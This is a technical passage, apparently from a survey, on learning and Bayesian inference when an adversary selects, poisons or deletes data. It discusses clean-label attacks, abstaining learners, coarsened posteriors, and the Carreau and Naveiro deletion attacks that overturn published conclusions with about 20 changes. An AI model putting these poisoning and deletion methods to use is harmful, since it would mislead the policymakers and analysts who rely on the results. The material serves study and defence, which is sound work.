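Larsen and colleagues break this guarantee with a class of VC dimension 1. The honest population consists of 2n equally common cases, each with a twin that never occurs in it. The true rule labels everything no, and each of the other candidates labels only one case and its twin yes. When 1,000 examples are drawn at random from 2,000 cases, about 600 cases appear exactly once. Each of these links the all-no labelling to another candidate's labelling. The all-no labelling can lose only one of these links, so the algorithm nearly always outputs no.

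The adversary adds the twin of every case in the sample. A rival labelling that marks one of those cases yes now differs from the all-no labelling in at least two places, so the link between them disappears. The new case is missing from the sample with probability at least 1/2. When it is missing, only one link remains, and either labelling can win it without breaking the limit of one loss. If the algorithm then chooses at random between the permitted options, it is wrong half the time, so its expected error is at least 1/4. A learner that picked any rule fitting the same data would be wrong about at most one of the 2n cases.

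Other leading methods take a majority vote among rules that each fit a different part of the data. On clean data, these rules are unlikely to make the same mistakes, so the vote corrects most of them. The adversary can make the rules share mistakes by adding a few copies of one correct example, enough that most parts of the data include it. In one of Larsen and colleagues' constructions, the added example excludes nearly every wrong rule except a thousand that share the same d mistakes, all on cases missing from the sample. A voting rule chosen at random from those that fit its part of the data will almost certainly be one of those thousand. This raises the error to order d log(n/d)/n, so the vote is no better than a single rule that fits the data.

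An adversary that must choose its examples without seeing the sample is weaker. In the example with twins, it wouldn't know which twins to add. If it added all of them, the new case's twin would be included, labelled no, and the learner could work out the new case's label from it. More generally, the added examples don't depend on which cases are in the random sample, so the new case is still interchangeable with the honest ones, and the one-inclusion graph algorithm keeps its guarantee of d / (n + 1).

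### When the extra data does harm

Larsen and colleagues list four open questions:

- Can any learner avoid the logarithmic factor?
- Does a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure from online learning, help?
- In problems with more than two labels, or with rules that leave some cases undefined, can any learner's error shrink to zero as n grows?
- Are there fast methods for problems that are learnable only because the learner knows something about the population?

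Mehrotra answered the first two questions in August 2026 (Johny, 2026, *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*). For every VC dimension of 2 or more, there is a class for which no learner can avoid the logarithmic factor, but for a VC dimension of 1, a learner can always avoid it. A finite Littlestone dimension doesn't guarantee that a learner can avoid it. The other two questions still seem to be open.

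Mehrotra's proof uses the same kind of argument as the limit on malicious errors, but the adversary adds only correct examples. It adds them until two possible true rules would produce the same dataset. The learner then has to guess about a case whose probability is of order log(n)/n.

This is a worst case over all classes, and Johny shows that many common classes avoid it. The bank could use the Closure algorithm, which accepts a borrower only when every candidate rule that fits the data does. If the candidates are ranges of scores, the algorithm accepts everyone between the lowest and the highest score of a borrower known to have repaid. This range always lies within the true one, and further correct examples can only extend it towards the true one. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if adding correct examples can only shrink the set of cases it gets wrong. An adversary who adds correct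 examples therefore cannot raise this learner's error above what it would have been on the random examples alone.

The Closure algorithm is insertion-stable for every class of candidate rules, but it learns well mainly when the overlap of any two rules in the class is also in the class. Ranges of scores have this property, since the overlap of two ranges is also a range. For classes with this property, the algorithm's expected error is less than (21d + 34)/n against any monotone adversary.

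Neither the VC dimension nor the Littlestone dimension predicts which classes are safe. Johny compares Mehrotra's hard class with the class of rules that accept at most two cases. Both classes have a VC dimension and a Littlestone dimension of 2, but the best error is of order log(n)/n for the first and 1/n for the second. It isn't yet clear whether linear rules, which add up weighted facts about a case and compare the total with a cut-off, are safe.

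### Attacks on one known case

Unlike the monotone adversary, an applicant who tampers with a bank's data to get a loan knows which case the learner will face next. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that classic work on data poisoning considered only adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate.

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (*Robust learning under clean-label attack*, 2021) study an attacker who knows the training set and the next case the learner must label, and who can add any number of correctly labelled examples. They measure the attackable rate, the probability that the attacker could make the learner get a new case wrong. The attacker can tailor the added examples to each case, so the attackable rate may be far higher than the error rate under any single attack.

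Suppose the candidates are ranges of scores, scores are spread evenly, and nobody repays. A learner who chooses the longest range that fits 1,000 random examples will accept the widest gap between the scores of known defaulters, which on average contains about 0.75 percent of applicants. To get an applicant with any new score accepted, an attacker can add genuine defaulters in the other gaps until the gap around that score is the widest. The attackable rate is therefore 100 percent, although the learner still misjudges few applicants after each attack. A learner who chooses the shortest range that fits would accept nobody here, and for any true range its attackable rate is at most of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

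Blum and colleagues show that the Closure algorithm gives the same protection for other classes in which the overlap of any two candidate rules is also a candidate. Linear rules are much harder to protect. With two or more facts per case, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate, however large the sample. A guarantee is possible if every case lies at least some minimum distance from the true boundary, but the sample it requires grows exponentially with the number of facts. The support vector machine, a standard method for linear rules, can need a sample that large even when the attacker adds only one example.

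In practice, an attacker may be able to add only a few examples. Blum and colleagues prove that if the attacker can add at most t examples, a sample of order dt/ε, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to keep the attackable rate below ε, where d is the VC dimension. They also prove that some classes require that many. For a VC dimension of 10, a limit of 100 added examples and an acceptable rate of 1 percent, this is about 100,000 examples, ignoring constants, compared with about 1,000 without an attacker.

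The attacker has similar power when it can replace a share η of the data. According to *Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning*, earlier work showed that the best achievable error is then of order dη. When d is 10, tampering with 0.1 percent of the data could therefore flip the decision for about 1 percent of applicants. The paper proves that if no candidate rule is perfect, the attack can add error of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 10 percent with the same numbers.

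Researchers have also carried out such attacks on neural networks. Blum and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which correctly labelled images made an image classifier misidentify a chosen picture, while its overall error rate barely changed.

### Why online learning doesn't settle the matter

Online learning makes no assumptions about where cases come from, so an adversary can choose the whole sequence. The learner predicts the answer for each case in turn and then sees the right answer. Theorists measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best candidate rule. If one candidate is always right, regret is the total number of mistakes, and the Littlestone dimension is the number the adversary can force even the best learner to make.

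A guarantee that holds for every sequence also holds for sequences that include hand-picked examples. But regret measures mistakes on the adversary's sequence, whereas the bank wants to be right about the general population. Suppose an adversary sends the bank a million applicants whose scores are all far below the cut-off. The bank could get every one right, and so have zero regret, but still know almost nothing about where the cut-off is.

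If the cases are random, low regret implies low error on fresh cases. A learner who makes at most M mistakes on n random cases can use what it has learned to predict fresh cases with an expected error of about M/n, because a fresh case is no different from the next one in the sequence. This reasoning fails once the adversary adds examples chosen in response to the random ones. In Mehrotra's hard class, some learner makes at most two mistakes on any sequence, but no learner can guarantee an error of order 1/n on fresh cases.

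A learner can also have unlimited regret on the adversary's sequence and still do well on fresh cases. If the rule is a cut-off, the adversary can keep asking about a score halfway between those of the highest-scoring known defaulter and the lowest-scoring known repayer, and say each time that the learner's answer is wrong. Some cut-off will always fit the answers, so this can go on forever, and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. But the gap between the two scores soon becomes so narrow that hardly any real applicant falls into it. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, so a learner can keep its error on fresh cases to order 1/n, whatever correct examples a monotone adversary adds.

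### Learners who can abstain

A learner may avoid these forced mistakes by declining to answer. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a sequence of T cases, some random and the rest injected by an adversary. All the labels are correct, and the learner sees each one after responding. The learner is penalized for every wrong prediction and for abstaining on a random case, but not for abstaining on an injected one. It is never told which cases were injected.

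A learner that knows the distribution of honest cases can limit both its mistakes and its abstentions. Suppose the rule is a cut-off score and there are a million cases. The true cut-off lies in the gap between the highest known defaulter and the lowest known repayer. While more than one in a million honest applicants fall into this gap, the learner answers every question. For a score inside the gap, it gives the answer that, if correct, would leave the larger part of the gap's population in doubt. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of that population, and 20 mistakes bring it below one in a million. The learner then abstains inside the gap, and can expect to do so for at most one honest applicant, however many cases the adversary injects.

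Goel and colleagues extended this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension, with a total error of order d² log T. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the number of mistakes to order d log T. They replace the population of the gap with

Θ = Σ βᵏρₖ, for k from 0 to d,

where ρₖ is the probability that the rules still in play can label k random honest cases in every possible way, and β is a weight that the learner chooses. If either answer would leave Θ large, the learner abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer that leaves Θ larger, so a mistake reduces Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes to

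d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

The expected number of abstentions on honest cases is at most 2T/β, where T is the number of cases. If T and β are both one million, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes per unit of VC dimension and, on average, abstains on at most two honest cases.

The task is much harder when the learner doesn't know the honest population. Goel and colleagues had a method only for classes of VC dimension 1 and a few others. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Its error grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of cases. Ignoring other factors, that is about 32,000 for a million cases.

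Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off against such an adversary. For any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can limit its mistakes to order T^α and its expected abstentions on honest cases to order d × T^(1 − α). For some classes, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The balanced choice gives about √(dT) of each, or 1,000 when T is a million and d is 1. These limits hold even if the honest cases don't come from a random source, as long as they arrive in random order. Blanchard and colleagues also have nearly matching results for linear rules and some other structured classes when the adversary reacts to the learner.

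These methods assume that every label is correct and that some candidate rule fits them all. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, allows random errors in the labels, but its method covers only cut-off rules and requires the learner to know the honest population. The thesis also corrects part of Goel and colleagues' argument for the case where the population is unknown.

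## Bayesian robustness and attacks on posteriors

A Bayesian posterior gives the learner a probability for every possible answer, but the usual calculation assumes that every data point came from the model, so a single false one can make the posterior badly wrong. Suppose a learner measures a quantity 100 times, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and starts with almost no idea what the quantity is. Ninety-nine of the measurements average 0, and an adversary has changed the other one to 1,000. The posterior centres on the overall average, which is 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner is almost certain that the quantity lies between 9.7 and 10.3, although none of the measurements is near that range.

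The trouble arises because the normal distribution gives large errors almost no probability. A value of 1,000 is so improbable when the quantity is near 0 that the learner instead infers that the other 99 measurements are all about 10 too low. Each measurement pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from it, however large that distance is.

A heavy-tailed likelihood allows for occasional wild values. With Student's t distribution and four degrees of freedom, for example, a measurement at distance r from the estimate pulls on it with strength

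5r / (4 + r²)

The pull is greatest at a distance of 2 and then fades. In the example, the value of 1,000 would move the estimate by less than a thousandth.

An adversary who knows the learner's heavy-tailed likelihood will avoid extreme values and put false data where it shifts the estimate most. If a tenth of a large sample is false and lies about 2 above the estimate, the estimate moves by about 0.18. The same adversary could move the median by at most 0.14. Heavy tails therefore limit the damage from false data about as well as the median does, but the learner still treats any true measurements it receives as a fair sample.

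### Changing the prior

Much of the work on Bayesian robustness is about the prior. In the 1980s, the statistician James Berger and colleagues studied the ε-contamination class, which contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × q

where π₀ is the learner's best attempt at a prior and q can be any distribution. The learner updates every prior in the class and reports the smallest and largest answers, much as the conservative learner did earlier with every possible selection rule. If the answers are close together, the choice of prior doesn't matter much.

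The formula looks like Huber's mixture model, but ε measures doubt about the prior rather than the share of false data. Suppose the learner with the false value of 1,000 had started with a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If ε is 0.1, the posterior mean can be anything from about 9.1 to 10.9. No prior in the class brings the posterior mean near 0, because each is combined with the same likelihood, which treats 1,000 as a genuine measurement.

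Selected evidence can pass this test easily. In the LessWrong coin problem, 70 heads and 30 tails, taken at face value, multiply the odds on the heads-leaning coin by 2⁴⁰. A learner who initially gave that coin a one in a million chance would still favour it by a million to one.

### Brittleness

A learner might go further and consider every model close to the original, as well as every prior. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, report that the resulting range of answers can be too wide to be useful. They measure closeness in several ways, including total variation distance. Under weak conditions, if the learner records the observations precisely enough, the posterior estimates cover every value the original model allowed, however small the permitted change to the model and however many observations the learner has.

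Their example has a single measurement between 0 and 1, which comes out at 0.5. The learner's model has an unknown parameter θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Measurements tend to be near 1 when θ is near 1 and near 0 when θ is near 0. The learner estimates the average measurement at about 0.5 both before and after seeing the data.

A second model is identical except in a tiny interval around 0.5, where it divides the probability by a billion for every θ below 0.999. If the interval is narrow enough, the two models make almost the same predictions. But the measurement fell in the interval, so a learner using the second model becomes almost certain that θ is above 0.999 and estimates the average at nearly 1. A similar change for every θ above 0.001 would bring the estimate close to 0.

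Partial knowledge of the prior doesn't prevent this. Suppose the learner requires only that the prior make the average equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Whatever the value of a single measurement accurate to a billionth, some prior that meets this requirement gives an estimate of at least 0.99.

One objection is that nobody would choose a model with a gap exactly where the data turned out to be. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in any robust Bayesian analysis depends on the data, so this objection would rule out all such analyses.

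The learner could instead exclude models that make the observed data very improbable, but this also limits what the learner can learn. In another example, the learner wants the probability that a measurement between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.75, and expects the average to be 0.375. Before any data, the learner's estimate of that probability can be at most 0.5. Suppose every permitted model gives the observed data a probability within a factor of α of some reference value. If α is 1, the limit stays at 0.5 after the learner sees the data, but the learner can't learn anything from them because they are equally probable under every model. If α is 2, the limit rises to 0.8, and if α is 10, it rises to 0.99.

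Applying the restriction to each observation separately doesn't help for long. The upper limit for n observations, each with a probability known to within a factor of γ, is

1 / (1 + γ⁻²ⁿ)

If γ is 1.01, a tolerance of about 1 percent for each observation, the limit is 0.88 for 100 observations and above 0.9999 for 500, because the tolerances accumulate as the sample grows.

*Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that the problem doesn't seem to be mainly due to Bayesian methods and applies more generally. But Owhadi and colleagues say that inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with coin tosses. Their example is a bag of 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. If a coin drawn from the bag lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 0.91, and a learner who thinks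 the bag holds 100 coins gets almost the same answer.

They also accept that the worst case for a given dataset isn't the only measure of robustness. Another possible measure is how often two similar priors would lead to different answers on data drawn at random. With enough data, priors that meet certain conditions all lead to the truth, but an arbitrarily small change to a prior can change whether it meets them.

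These results seem less threatening when the adversary controls only the data, because the extreme answers come from changing the model after seeing the measurements. An analyst who sees the data first and reports only a posterior can make such changes. A learner who relies on that posterior should find out whether the analyst fixed the model in advance.

### Giving every observation less weight

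Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suggest a way to allow for small errors in the data or the model without specifying what they are. They suppose that the model generated some ideal data, and they condition on the real data being close to the ideal data, whereas standard Bayesian inference conditions on the exact data observed. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is the average log likelihood ratio between two distributions. Because the learner doesn't know how close the two datasets are, the permitted distance is random, with mean 1/α.

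The result, which they call a coarsened posterior, has a simple approximation. The learner raises the likelihood of each observation to a power below 1:

posterior ∝ prior × Π p(xᵢ | θ)^(α / (α + n))

This is equivalent to having a smaller sample. If α is 100, then 1,000 observations count as about 91, and even a million count as slightly less than 100. When n is much smaller than α, the exponent is close to 1 and the posterior is nearly the ordinary one.

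Miller and Dunson test this on a coin that is either fair or has some unknown bias, with equal prior probabilities. Suppose the coin is fair but small recording errors make 51 percent of the tosses appear as heads. After 100,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is less than one in a million. Miller and Dunson set α to 1,250 to tolerate shifts of about 2 percentage points. The coarsened posterior probability that the coin is fair then levels off at about 0.96 as the number of tosses grows. If 56 percent of the tosses appear as heads, well outside the tolerance, that probability falls to about 0.003 as the sample grows.

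The method also helps decide how complicated a model should be. In one simulation, the data come from two groups whose distributions are slightly skewed. As the sample grows, a standard method that assumes each group is normally distributed adds more and more groups to reproduce the skew, while the coarsened version still finds two.

The drawback is that the learner never becomes certain. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate when the data may be corrupted, but the approach wastes information if the corruption is smaller than expected.

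A coarsened posterior limits confidence but doesn't correct for data that are all biased in the same direction. The exponent multiplies every log likelihood ratio by the same positive number, so it can't change which hypothesis the data favour. With α at 100, the learner who saw the false value of 1,000 would still estimate the quantity at 10, and the posterior standard deviation would rise only from 0.1 to 0.14.

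The LessWrong coin shows that even the right α may not be enough. The sender makes a coin that lands heads a third of the time look like one that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The relative entropy of this distortion is 0.28 (in natural logarithms), so a learner who correctly expected its size would set α to 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6. The 100 tosses would then count as about 3.5, and the evidence would shrink from a trillion to one to about 2.6 to one, still in favour of the wrong coin.

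Miller and Dunson assume the corruption is small, and say that a learner who can easily model how the data were corrupted should do that rather than use their method.

### Modelling the manipulator

To model an adversary, a learner needs to predict the adversary's actions. Disclosure games do this by assuming that both sides know each other's aims and options. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) argues that this assumption is unrealistic in security, because adversaries try to conceal such information. It uses adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009. The learner assigns probabilities to the adversary's aims, costs and beliefs, and works out what the adversary would do in each case. The learner can then include the resulting probability of each possible manipulation in the likelihood.

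For example, suppose that a tenant asks for a letter from the most recent former tenant of a flat, so that the landlord can't choose which letter to show. As before, 80 percent of former tenants recommend a good flat and 40 percent recommend a bad one. But if the letter is unfavourable, the landlord could replace it with a forgery. The tenant thinks that a favourable letter is worth 1,000 to the landlord. Forging one has an expected cost, which depends on the risk and consequences of being caught. The tenant thinks this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4,000, whether or not the flat is good. The landlord will forge a letter if the cost is below 1,000, so the tenant gives this a probability of 1/4. Then

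P(favourable letter | good flat) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.85

P(favourable letter | bad flat) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio is about 1.55 instead of 2. If the tenant first thought the flat equally likely to be good or bad, a favourable letter raises the probability that it is good to 0.61, compared with 0.67 if forgery were impossible. An unfavourable letter still lowers the probability to 0.25, since this landlord would never forge one.

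The answer is only as accurate as the tenant's guess about costs. If the landlord is certain to forge a letter when necessary, a favourable letter is no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.5. The value of a favourable letter to the landlord also depends on how much the landlord expects the tenant to trust it. A fuller analysis would include what the landlord thinks the tenant suspects, and so on, until the tenant stops and uses a guess for the next level.

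*Hypothesis Testing in Presence of Adversaries* (González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2021) develops this kind of model for choosing between hypotheses. The adversary may alter the data the decision-maker receives or the process that generates the data.

Baio and Corradi (2004), in *Handling Manipulated Evidence*, apply a simpler model to a fictional case in which someone has shot a policeman. The investigator initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the suspect's guilt. A witness then identifies the suspect as the gunman. This testimony has a probability of 0.9 if the suspect is guilty and 0.3 if not. If the testimony is genuine, the probability of guilt rises to 0.75.

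Suppose there is a probability of 0.5 that someone has manipulated the witness. Baio and Corradi assume that a manipulated witness identifies the suspect with probability 0.6, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Allowing for both possibilities, the witness identifies a guilty suspect with probability 0.75 and an innocent one with probability 0.45, so an identification raises the probability of guilt only to 0.625.

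They chose 0.6 because it is the average of 0.9 and 0.3. An identification is therefore equally likely with or without manipulation, so the investigator needs other evidence to judge whether it is genuine. The table shows how the probability of guilt changes as more evidence arrives. Each doubtful item has a prior probability of 0.5 of being manipulated.

| Evidence so far | Items the investigator doubts | Guilt, if everything is genuine | Guilt, allowing for manipulation |
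|---|---|---|---|
| A witness identifies the suspect | Witness | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| The suspect's wife provides an alibi | Witness | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| A video shows the suspect near the crime | Witness | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| The same evidence | Witness and wife | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| A doorman supports the alibi | Witness and wife | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Bullets match the suspect's gun, but a test for firing a gun is negative | Witness, wife and bullets | 0.82 | 0.22 |

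The evidence is the same in the third and fourth rows, but the probability of guilt triples because the investigator also begins to doubt the wife, whose alibi was the strongest evidence of innocence. An adversary might therefore do well to cast suspicion on genuine evidence instead of inventing false evidence.

The model assumes that manipulation is independent of guilt, which is often unrealistic. Suppose instead that someone tries to frame half of innocent suspects and no guilty ones, and that a manipulated witness always identifies the suspect. The witness then identifies a guilty suspect with probability 0.9 and an innocent one with probability 0.65, so the probability of guilt after an identification is 0.58 instead of 0.625.

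Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, extend the idea to machine learning. They treat the attacker as a random process that turns a true input into an altered one. One of their two defences takes the input received and infers how likely each possible true input is. For instance, a bank might believe that 70 percent of applicants who report an income of 50,000 are honest and the rest earn 40,000. If 5 percent of people who earn 50,000 default and 15 percent of people who earn 40,000 do, the bank should expect 8 percent of these applicants to default.

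This defence can be slow, and it requires the learner to calculate how likely the attacker was to produce each altered input. The other defence does most of its computation during training, by fitting the model to simulated attacks on the training examples. Adversarial training, a standard defence that trains the model against the worst attack, is a limiting case of this approach. Arce and colleagues found that training on a range of possible attacks can also protect a model against kinds of attack that were not used in training.

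Both defences assume that the original training data are clean. They protect a bank from an applicant who lies on a form, but not from one who has altered its records of past loans. Naveiro and colleagues describe extending such defences to poisoned training data as a natural next step.

### Steering a posterior with true data

An attacker who deletes and repeats true observations can be hard to defend against, since every number in the data is genuine. Carreau and colleagues study attacks on what they call an oblivious Bayesian, who never considers that someone may have altered the data. The attacker gives each observation a weight wᵢ, so that the learner unknowingly computes

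posterior ∝ prior × Π p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

A weight of 0 deletes the observation, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 duplicates it. In a coarsened posterior, every observation has the same weight, α / (α + n). The attacker can give observations different weights, and so can change the posterior's centre as well as its width. To avoid detection, the attacker keeps the total number of changes within a limit.

The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the full dataset, the prior and the likelihood. In a simulation with 100 observations, the true relationship between two quantities has a slope of 0.3, and the attacker wants the posterior for the slope to centre on zero and everything else to stay the same. With 20 changes, the posterior largely overlaps the attacker's target, and with 30 its centre is almost exactly zero. The most useful observations to change are those with the most influence on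 the slope, so noisy data with more outliers seem easier to manipulate.

The table summarises attacks on three real datasets, the last of them by Naveiro and colleagues.

| Data | Quantity under attack | Observations changed | Posterior mean before | Posterior mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Effect of the number of rooms on price | 30 of 404 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Microcredit trial in Mexico | Effect of credit on business profits | 20 of 16,560 | −4.71 | 6.28 |
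| Soil by the river Meuse | Association between frequent flooding and zinc | 20 of 152 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

In the Boston data, the attack mainly removed expensive houses with many rooms and cheap ones with few. The estimated effect of a house's age barely moved, so anyone who checked only that estimate would have missed the attack. The attack also changed similar houses when Carreau and colleagues used a different prior, so an attacker with plenty of data may not need to know the learner's prior.

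The microcredit trial offered credit to a random selection of businesses. With the original data, the 95 percent interval for the effect of credit on profits just included zero, so there was no good evidence that credit helped. After the attack changed about one observation in 800, the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, which might have led a policymaker to expand the programme. This attack was less precise than the one on house prices because it also changed the estimated variability of profits.

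A coarsened posterior would have blocked this attack. If each business counted as half an observation, the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide, running from roughly −2.5 to 15. But the estimate would still be about 6, and an attacker who expected the wider interval could make more changes.

Carreau and colleagues consider whether a learner could protect itself by removing duplicates. They point out that real datasets often contain genuine duplicates, and that an attacker can use only deletions, which are much harder to detect.

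Naveiro and colleagues consider an attacker who cares about one number or one decision, as in the radon example, rather than the whole posterior. The attacker also knows the learner's data and model.

A simulation with 200 observations and two explanatory variables, whose correlation is 0.8, compares a careless attacker with a careful one. Both want to reduce the first variable's coefficient from about 2 to zero and may change up to half of the observations, but the careful attacker also tries to leave everything else unchanged. The careless attacker succeeds, but the second coefficient moves from about −0.8 to 0.7. With the careful attacker, the second coefficient moves only to about −0.6, but the first falls only to about 0.5. When the correlation is 0.2, both attackers do about equally well.

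An attacker may also want to create doubt without changing the estimate. In another simulation, Naveiro and colleagues increased the variance of the posterior more than tenfold while its mean stayed close to the original value. That would suit a company that wants regulators to wait for more research.

On the Meuse data, the attack could only delete sites. Deleting 20 moved the 95 percent interval for the association between flooding and zinc from [0.18, 0.66] to [−0.21, 0.30]. The original interval might have supported limits on building in flood-prone areas. Deleting the 20 sites that individually gave the most support to the association had much less effect. The sites the attack deleted were spread along the river, and some flooded often and others rarely, so someone looking for suspicious gaps, such as missing records from polluted sites that often flood, might find little.

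### How few deletions overturn a conclusion

A learner can use the same idea to check a conclusion before relying on it. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager examine how far a result could move if someone removed a small share of the data. They found that removing less than 1 percent of the sample reverses some results from prominent economics studies, even when the standard errors are small.

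This is possible because a standard error measures uncertainty from random sampling, and deletion isn't random. Suppose a study of 10,000 people finds an average effect of 0.025 standard deviations. The standard error is 0.01, so the result is 2.5 standard errors from zero and most researchers would call it significant. But in normally distributed data, removing the highest 1 percent of values lowers the average by about 0.027 standard deviations, which makes the effect negative. With a million people, the standard error would be 0.001, but removing the highest 1 percent would lower the average by the same amount.

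Checking every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each observation influences the result and ranks the observations by that estimate. The researcher then repeats the analysis once without the most influential ones to see how much the result actually changes. The worst possible set of deletions must change it at least as much. A reversal therefore proves that the conclusion is fragile, but if there is none, deleting a different set might still reverse it.

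According to Naveiro and colleagues, the simplest version of their attack is essentially the same calculation when it uses only deletions and targets a single posterior average. It ranks the observations once, using the original posterior, so the ranking becomes outdated as deletions move the posterior. On the Meuse data, an attack based on a single ranking failed to remove the association between flooding and zinc even with 40 deletions. The two best methods, which repeatedly adjusted the weights of all observations as the posterior moved, nearly removed it with 20. A simpler method that ranked the observations again after each deletion needed 30. An audit that ranks the data only once could therefore make a conclusion look safer than it is, and Naveiro and colleagues suggest using their attacks as a stricter test.

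An audit can examine only the data that the learner has. If an adversary has already deleted observations, the audit can show the effect of further deletions but cannot recover what the missing observations would have shown. It may still reveal that the conclusion is fragile if the adversary made as few changes as possible, because the result is then close to the threshold. In the microcredit example, the interval began at 0.02 after the attack, so a few more deletions could easily make it include zero again. In the radon example, the expected health cost ended only about 1 percent below the cost of the work. An adversary who can make more changes can push the result further past the threshold, and the false conclusion may then pass the audit.

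## A second source or a chance to check

An audit can't recover observations that an adversary has deleted, but somebody else may have kept a copy. A second sender can supply what the first one left out. The sender also has less room to mislead a learner who can independently check even one fact.

### Opposed senders

Suppose a rival landlord has copies of the same ten letters about the flat and wants the tenant to rent elsewhere. The landlord shows the seven letters that recommend the flat, and the rival shows the three that complain about it. A tenant who takes every letter at face value doubles the odds for each recommendation and divides them by three for each complaint. The combined evidence is 2⁷ / 3³, or about 4.7 to 1 in favour of the flat, the same as if the tenant had seen the full set from the start. If only the landlord had shown letters, the same tenant would have put the evidence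 at 128 to 1.

With one interested sender, unraveling works only if the learner knows what the sender might be hiding and is suspicious of silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that the learner may not need to do either when senders with sufficiently opposed interests compete. The tenant above, for example, didn't need to know how many letters there were or what either landlord wanted.

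Their result requires both senders to hold the relevant evidence and the learner to be able to verify whatever they show. It also requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one sender prefers the decision the learner would make with all the facts. That sender then has a reason to reveal more if the learner is about to make a different decision.

According to *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, courts rely on a similar theory because either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when the question is which of two boxes holds a diamond. But many real questions have more than two sides.

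For example, suppose both landlords' flats are in the same building, which is about to have a year of noisy repairs. The tenant values either flat at 60 without the repairs and 30 with them, and values staying where they are at 40. A tenant who knew about the repairs would stay in their current home. Each landlord has an even chance of getting a tenant who doesn't know and no chance of getting one who does, so neither mentions the repairs. The trusting tenant moves into a flat worth 30. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in such cases the learner needs scepticism as well as competition. A tenant who knew that landlords receive a repair schedule could ask to see it, and treat a refusal as bad news.

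Competition can even reduce what the learner finds out. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug that works well for one patient in five. Half of patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can publish a test that shows which patients its own drug suits. If neither publishes, each sells to 25 percent of patients, and if both publish, each sells to 34 percent. But if only one publishes, it sells to 20 percent and its rival sells to 40 percent, because some patients who learn that the tested drug won't suit them try the other one. Each company therefore does better by not publishing, whatever its rival does, although both would sell more if they agreed to publish.

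This changes if each company can also test its rival's drug, since it would gladly publish the results. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is never less informative than collusion, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender can by itself produce any more informative result the group could produce together. The theorem assumes the senders act at the same time. If they take turns, each may stay quiet for fear of provoking the others into revealing more.

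Opposed senders can also help when neither is fully informed. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, shows that hearing two opposed parties is better than relying on an arbitrator's own investigation, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from being able to place the burden of proof on the party more likely to have proof. Suppose two firms are equally likely to be right about a contract. The buyer can prove its case 90 percent of the time when it is right, and the seller 30 percent of the time when it is right. If neither offers proof, the arbitrator should rule for the seller, because a buyer in the right would probably have had proof. This ruling is wrong only when the buyer is right but can't prove it, which happens in 5 percent of cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone, finds the truth 60 percent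 of the time (the average for the two firms) and otherwise guesses will be wrong in 20 percent of cases.

A learner sometimes does better with two senders on the same side than with two opposed ones. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2013 paper by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, which finds that this can happen when senders may have no evidence. Suppose that each of two referees for the students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0 has an independent one-half chance of having seen a student's transcript. If one referee wants the employer's estimate to be high and the other wants it to be low, the employer's expected squared error is 0.167. If both want a high estimate, they never reveal a grade below 2.67, but the employer can infer more from their silence, and the error falls to 0.148. An employer who ignored their silence would have an error of 0.208, so a naive learner does better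 with opposed referees.

### Checking one fact

A learner may be able to check only some of a sender's claims. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who always wants a request accepted and a listener who can check only one of two facts. The listener commits in advance to a rule that determines which fact to check and when to accept the request.

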